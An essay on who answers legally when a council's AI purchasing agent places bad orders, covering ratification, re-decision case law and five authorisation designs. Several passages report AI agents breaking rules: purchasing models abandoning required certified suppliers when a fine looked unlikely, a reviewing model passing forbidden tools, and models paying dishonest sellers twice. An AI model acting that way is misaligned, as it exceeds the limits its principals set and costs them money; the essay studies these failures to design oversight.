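Ratification takes more than a general expression of approval. DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and identify the conduct she is adopting. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

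DeMott's example is *Siener v Zeff*, a 2008 case from Colorado. A lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking that money. The court held that the client's actions did not clearly amount to ratification, because nothing he had signed for the fund stated that accepting its money would ratify the settlement.

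If the officer writes on Monday that she approves everything the agent did last week, her message probably fails both requirements. It doesn't single out any of the 400 orders, and she doesn't know that one of them was for the wrong salt.

However, ignorance does not always protect a principal. According to the WBK Firm's *Judgment Entered in Lenders’ Favor on TCPA Unlawful Text Message Claim*, a principal takes the risk of not knowing if she ratifies without investigating, despite knowing facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. An officer who dismisses a warning about the grade and then approves the order could be in this position.

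A person or organization can also ratify an agent's act by carrying on as usual. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a jury decide whether a student-loan company had ratified unlawful phone calls by debt collectors. Delnero recounts that the company had found the alleged violations in its audits and still accepted the payments the collectors brought in. A council that reads a weekly report of its agent's overspending and keeps accepting the deliveries takes a similar risk.

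The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* explains that a principal can ratify an act only if whoever did it was, or claimed to be, an agent. Software cannot be a legal agent, though an AI agent that signs its emails "on behalf of the council" seems to claim to be one. Whether the council can ratify the order will seldom matter, because under the tool rule the order is usually the council's own from the start. If it isn't, the officer can place a new order herself.

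### What counts as a real second look

Ratification has a narrower role in public law. The London dock board, for example, could not ratify the suspensions its port manager had imposed. Someone with the power to decide usually has to decide again, and may be tempted just to sign the old decision.

In *Intercollegiate Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Copyright Royalty Board and Librarian of Congress* (Garland, 2015), an American court considered how much more is necessary. In 2011 three copyright judges had set a minimum fee of $500 a year for each station or channel that played recordings online. An association of college and school radio stations wanted a lower fee for small stations. In 2012 the court threw out the decision because the judges' appointments were unconstitutional, and the Librarian of Congress appointed three new judges.

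The body that collects the royalties asked the new judges to reinstate the old decision, while the stations wanted new hearings. The judges instead reread the whole record, including sixty exhibits and testimony from fifteen witnesses, and said they were free to reach completely different conclusions. They gave both sides ten days to identify anything that had depended on a witness's manner. They also reviewed evidence their predecessors had excluded, explained why it would not have helped the stations, and then set the fee at $500.

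The appeals court upheld the new decision. The new judges had all the powers of the old ones and decided independently, so reaching the same result did not matter. Garland contrasted this with *Ryder v United States* (1995), in which a higher military court could not cure a faulty appointment below because it had less power than the lower court to revise facts and sentences. Rereading a record is not enough if a statute requires the decision-maker to hold the hearing in person.

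The case concerned appointments, not delegation or software, but its reasoning fits the roofers' situation fairly well. A manager who can check only whether the agent followed the rule against early payment is in the same position as the higher court in *Ryder*. An officer who can pay the £3,000 and reads the letter with an open mind truly reconsiders the firm's case, even if she refuses to pay.

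The officer needs to read the letter itself, though. The new judges read a record that the radio stations and their opponents had put together. If she reads only the agent's summary, the agent has chosen her evidence, and she may repeat its mistake.

### Acting first and authorising later

One objection to repair is that it rewards institutions for ignoring the rules. If the council can always fix a decision later, it may as well let the agent act and find an officer only when somebody complains. Parliament made a similar repair on a larger scale when it retrospectively validated HMRC's automated notices and penalties.

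Private law recognises the danger. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option that only the principal holds. Suppose the council can choose whether to ratify an order for 40 tonnes of salt at £120 a tonne. If a cold spell raises the price to £150, it ratifies and saves £1,200. If the price falls to £90, it refuses, and the supplier may have turned down other buyers in the meantime. American law lets the supplier withdraw before the council ratifies. English law does not, but it requires the council to ratify within a reasonable time. German law lets the supplier demand an answer and treats two weeks' silence as a refusal. The German rule seems the fairest because it ends the uncertainty without letting either side speculate for long.

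American public law has a partial safeguard. In *Landry v FDIC* (2000), the same appeals court refused to let an agency's own later review excuse a faulty appointment, because courts would then never rule on such arrangements. The copyright judges' second decision came only after a court had cancelled the first. But the appeals court was lenient in an earlier case, when it let the Federal Election Commission revive a lawsuit after the same voting members had deliberated for three days, while accepting that they might have rubber-stamped it.

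Banning repair would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If the agent had granted the roofers' request without authority, and they had already paid their staff, they would want an officer to be able to confirm the payment. Repair is harder to defend when the delay itself causes the harm. The court upheld the copyright fee for 2011 to 2015 in August 2015, but the stations could still have got money back if they had won. A new decision in March is too late for roofers who needed to pay wages on a Friday in December. The council should then offer compensation as well as a new decision, or it will have little reason to get the next one right the first time.

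A successful challenge to one decision also leaves the others in place. If the agent has refused 60 requests under the same invalid rule, the roofers' victory does not automatically help the other 59 firms. Sales thinks courts may have to design orders that give an authority time to correct past decisions without scrapping a generally effective system. That is reasonable if the authority has to contact the people affected. Most of them will never complain on their own, because they don't know that no human read their letters.

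### What the roofers need to find out

Bringing a claim may be getting easier. *Decision making machines* (Clapp and Lewin, 2026) quotes Lord Briggs, another Supreme Court judge, on AI-generated claims. He expects a draft to be enough to get someone without a lawyer "through the court door", even if it falls short of a lawyer's work. The roofers would still need to know what to complain about, and a court case would take far longer than they have.

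Anyone in their position needs to be able to find out who decided and get a new decision. In the refusal email, the council could give a reference number that leads to all three records, say whether a person read the request or a standing rule settled it, and name an officer who has the power to pay and will read their letter before Friday.

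## One week of purchases under five authorisation designs

The roofers need a council officer to read their letter before Friday. She also has 400 orders to deal with that week, and how the council authorises them determines how much time she has left and who answers when an order goes wrong.

### Five questions about any order

The rules on delegation, decisions, dictation, fettering and repair each supply a question.

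1. Could the holder of the power pass it to whoever, or whatever, used it?
2. Did someone with the power reach a conclusion, either on this matter or on a rule that settles it?
3. Was that person free to refuse, with enough time and information to know whether to?
4. Could an unusual case reach someone able to treat it differently?
5. Can an outsider find out who decided, and get the decision made again?

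An order for printer paper hardly needs the fourth question, but a hardship request needs all five.

### Eight bad orders

Suppose eight of the week's 400 orders are bad. One is the eleventh £4,800 order from the same salt supplier, which takes the total past £50,000 and so should go to the committee. Five contain mistakes visible in the paperwork, such as a price above the quotation. The other two are for goods the council already has in a storeroom that its stock system doesn't cover. Ten hardship requests also arrive, including the roofers'.

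These figures and the rates below are all invented. The 30% comes from the imaginary test in which the officer rejected 6 of 20 planted orders.

| Design | Why it stops bad orders | Expected number stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves every order | She spots 30% of all eight | 2.4 |
| Standing rules, with exceptions referred back | The rules send her four of the eight, and she spots 80% | 3.2 |
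| Second model reviews every order | It can see five of the mistakes, and flags 80% | 4.0 |
| Signed mandate with total spending caps | The cap blocks the eleventh salt order | 1.0 |
| Named officer reads the riskiest 100 | They include six of the eight, and she spots 80% | 4.8 |

The named officer comes first only because the risk score is good. If the 100 orders with the highest risk scores included five of the bad orders, she would stop 4.0 of them, the same as the second model. If they included three, she would stop 2.4, no better than if she approved everything quickly.

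The number of errors stopped is also only part of the comparison. The next table applies the five questions.

| Design | Power properly passed on? | Did someone decide? | Free and equipped to refuse? | Exception heard? | Decider found, decision redone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every order | Officer keeps it, but the eleventh order is the committee's | Only on orders she considers | Free, but short of time | No, unless letters need approval too | Her name appears, but may mislead |
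| Standing rules | Yes, if they leave the agent no real choice | Yes, on the rule or the exception | Yes, for what reaches her | Yes, if the rules refer it | Yes |
| Second model | No | No | Nobody is there to refuse | Only if the model passes it on | Only if the council names someone |
| Mandate with caps | Yes, within her own power | On the conditions only | Yes, when she signs | Rarely | Signer yes, but payment may be hard to reverse |
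| Named officer | Yes for the 100 | Yes for the 100, no for the rest | Yes for the 100 | Yes, if she reads all ten requests | Yes |

The supplier can usually bill the council under any of these designs. The remaining question is which person or company in the chain behind the order has to explain a mistake, correct it and pay for it.

### Approving every order

The officer has five hours to review the orders, or 45 seconds for each. She can refuse any of them but seldom knows enough to do so. Sending her fewer orders might make the council safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who starts to tire after 50 requests. In the model, 39% of dangerous actions get through when the reviewer is sent every action, and 22% get through when the reviewer is sent 72% of actions. The model assumes that the reviewer tires instead of measuring it, so it shows only that sending fewer requests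 can be safer.

The salt orders reach her as eleven separate purchases of £4,800, scattered among the rest. Human approvers miss this pattern too. US federal rules forbid staff from splitting a purchase to stay under a card limit, but Jackson Kelly's *Short Take* reports that an audit at the General Services Administration found some approving officials weren't consistently looking for splits.

The hardship requests may never reach her. Refusing one spends no money, so the refusal isn't an order, and the agent can send it as routine correspondence.

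When one of these orders goes wrong, the council should usually answer for it, because it set the pace. American practice supports this, although its starting rule is strict. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, a federal official who certifies a payment must repay it personally if the certificate was wrong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has held that pressure of work is no excuse.

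GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) excused an official at the National Science Foundation who certified between 3,000 and 4,000 payments a month. A colleague had entered the wrong contractor's code, so $115,691 meant for the Aerospace Corporation went to the Aerospace Research Corporation, which later went bankrupt. The foundation's procedure required the official to check the amount, not the payee. GAO thought that making him examine the papers behind every payment would be an undue burden, and he had no reason to suspect the system.

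The two positions are consistent if a busy official must still do the checks the procedure assigns her, while the institution answers for what the procedure leaves out. The purchasing officer should therefore answer for an order for 4,000 chairs, which anyone would notice in 45 seconds, or for a warning she dismissed, and the council for the mistakes she had no time to find. The council's case is weaker than the Foundation's, because a programme officer at the Foundation had already confirmed that the contractor had done the work, whereas nobody has considered the council's orders before they reach the purchasing officer.

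### Standing rules with exceptions referred back

A precise rule, like the officer's rule for restocking road salt, settles every order made under it. The design fails when a rule leaves a real choice open, for example by specifying only "a suitable grade", or when the officer marks so many categories "ask" that most of the 400 orders come back to her.

It can also fail because software misapplies a clear rule. Yan tested a model that sorted an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. Under a simulated rule of "never", the model let through 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked.

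Written instructions are no safer. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing chatbot under an environmental regulation, when certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Gemini 3 Flash always used certified suppliers when given a plain command to do so, but only 34% of the time once the prompt mentioned a small and unlikely fine. Several of these models are now old. The council can avoid the problem by putting limits on price, quantity and supplier into the purchasing system itself, which can also add up the salt orders and send the eleventh to the committee.

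The roofers do well here if one rule sends the officer every request that mentions wages.

Whoever wrote the rule should answer for an order that follows it, since that person decided what the council would buy. If the agent breaks a clear rule, the council should answer, because it could have enforced the rule in software. The council may then have a claim against the developer.

### Review by a second model

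The second model stops more bad orders than the officer does when she approves everything. If the council also gave it the running totals, it would detect the eleventh salt order and stop 4.8 bad orders on average, as many as the named officer does.

It would still have no information about the storeroom. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on American food benefits with the same limitation. AI could flag a wage that a caseworker had copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job the applicant had never disclosed. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with error rates of at least 6%. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two together brought 26. In the median jurisdiction, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. These results depend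 on assumed detection rates, but they suggest a second model is more useful for directing a person's attention than for replacing her.

If the model approves an order that no rule settles, no person has decided to make the purchase. Likewise, no person has decided on a hardship refusal that the model passes as harmless.

The council should answer for these orders, through a manager it names in advance. That manager chose to let purchases go out without a person considering them, and can switch the arrangement off. The purchasing officer shouldn't answer for them, and her name shouldn't appear on the orders. The developer should share the cost if its reviewing model missed something the developer had told the council it would catch.

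### A signed mandate with total spending caps

A mandate with a £50,000 limit per supplier handles the split orders better than a tired person would. The other seven bad orders go through because they fit within the limits, which restrict how much the council can lose but don't establish whether it needs the goods.

Some losses appear only after every approval is complete. In the simulated businesses of *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), every model spent part of its buying budget with fraudulent suppliers, and 53.4% of that money went on defective goods. The quotation for such an order can look good, and none of the five designs catches the problem, so the council also needs someone to inspect deliveries.

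The roofers gain nothing from a mandate. The agent needs one to pay them early, but can refuse without one.

The officer should answer for a purchase that meets the conditions she signed, provided she had time to consider them. If the finance department forgot to enter the £50,000 limit, the department is at fault. A merchant or payment company that accepts an order outside the mandate should bear the loss, because it could see the conditions and was responsible for checking them.

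### A named officer who reads the riskiest 100

Reading 100 orders properly takes the officer five hours. She needs another hour for the ten hardship requests and one more to read 20 randomly chosen orders from the remaining 300. The council therefore has to give her seven hours.

This workload can differ between agents even when their accuracy is similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, a person would have to read about 157 of 400 orders with the first system and 118 with the second.

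The random sample will rarely stop a bad order, and it may take months to show what the risk score misses. If two of the 300 unread orders are bad each week, there is about a one in four chance that ten weeks of samples will include none of the bad ones.

Under the U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies*, an official who follows an approved sampling procedure in good faith isn't liable for a payment that the sampling left unchecked, as long as the agency tries diligently to recover the money. But in *Payment Processing* (2003), GAO, the federal audit office, rejected a sampling plan from a Defense Department payments centre. Staff would have checked every manually processed payment of $500,000 or more and sampled the rest, covering over 53% of the money instead of 6.5%. GAO objected that the centre seemed to have based the sample size on how many staff were available, when it should have started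 from an acceptable level of risk.

The council's figure of 100 has the same defect, since it comes from the officer's timetable. GAO's cost test is a better basis. Under that test, sampling saves money if the cost of checking the sample, plus the expected losses from errors in the unchecked payments, is less than the cost of checking everything.

If the officer's time costs £30 an hour, reading all 400 orders costs £600 and stops 6.4 bad ones, while reading only the riskiest 100 costs £150 and stops 4.8. The second option saves the council £450 but lets through 1.6 more bad orders, so it saves money overall only if each of those costs less than about £281. A bad order for stationery may cost less than that, but one load of useless salt costs £4,800. The council should probably pay for more reading, or write precise rules for more of the 300 orders the officer doesn't read.

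The officer should answer for the 100 orders she reads, because she has the time and information to refuse them. For the other 300, she should answer for running the sample honestly and acting on what it shows. The council should bear the losses on those 300, since it chose not to pay for anyone to read them. Sampling doesn't make those orders her decisions, so nobody has decided the ones that no rule settles.

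### Do the tests ask more of software than of staff?

Managers sign papers their staff have prepared, and few people ask whether the managers read them, so the five questions could seem unfair to a council that uses software for the same work. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues similarly worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill rejects that reasoning in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, while Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

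That dispute concerns how well anyone can explain a decision. The five questions mostly concern who made it, and an organisation with human staff can usually identify that person. In GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and* (2002), officials worried that one senior person at an airport would approve as many as 1,000 employees' time records. GAO was satisfied because supervisors who knew the hours their staff had worked would already have approved each record. The senior person only had to verify that the data had arrived intact. Without those supervisors, the senior person would have been approving records that nobody had checked, as the purchasing officer does when she approves an AI agent's purchases without reading them.

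The objection does hold against a council that tests only its software. If human buyers place some of the orders, the council should plant bad orders among theirs too.

### Do private users owe anyone a considered decision?

Someone who lets an agent book her holiday has no duty to anyone else to judge the hotel herself, so she can ignore the questions about deciding and about hearing exceptions. For her, a mandate with a spending cap is probably the best of the five designs, because it limits her losses and takes little of her time.

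She still needs to know whether the agent did what she allowed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) treats this as a question to settle first in any dispute, and it can be hard to answer even for a simple instruction. Telling an agent to place the regular grocery order every Sunday implies that it has some discretion, perhaps over what to do when the usual bread has sold out. She also needs a way to reverse a mistake. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* finds no clear answer in US law on whether the user, developer, bank or merchant should bear the cost of an incorrect payment.

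The objection therefore exempts most private shopping from the full test, but not decisions where a private person owes someone else their own judgement, as a trustee does when investing a child's inheritance. The child could fairly complain that the trustee was supposed to consider the investment personally.

### Would the software judge better?

An officer who catches 30% of planted errors is a poor safeguard, and the best models probably already do better on routine payment checks. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 without a payment or budget error. But GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. When sellers asked for a second payment for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times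 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. The purchases were tiny, and the company behind the benchmark also runs the service it used to test the models. Even so, the models differed enough that the council should test the one it uses.

The models were worse at working out what to believe than at paying correctly. The best model averaged about 74 out of 100 on research questions that required buying information and interpreting it. Choosing a grade of salt involves some of both skills.

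People and software can also do better together. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court judgments with an AI assistant generally outperformed both unaided people and the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covered over 41,000 human decisions, accuracy was higher when a person and an AI system judged each case separately, with a tiebreaker for disagreements, than when the person received the system's advice. People weren't good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect. The order of work may therefore matter, and the officer should write down her own view of a hardship request before she sees the agent's.

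This objection is strong for price checks, duplicate payments and running totals, and the council should give that work to software. It is weaker for the roofers' request, which may have no correct answer. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes research in which sympathy for a defendant slightly influenced human judges but not AI models, which applied the law. That consistency is useful for checking invoices, but the council adopted its hardship policy so that somebody would consider a firm's circumstances.

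A model with better instructions might weigh those circumstances more fairly than a hurried officer. The council could then ask Parliament for a power to let software decide, like the one in the Social Security Act 1998 for some benefits. Until it has that power, the agent can put the frozen bank account and Friday's wages at the top of the officer's screen, but she has to decide whether to pay.
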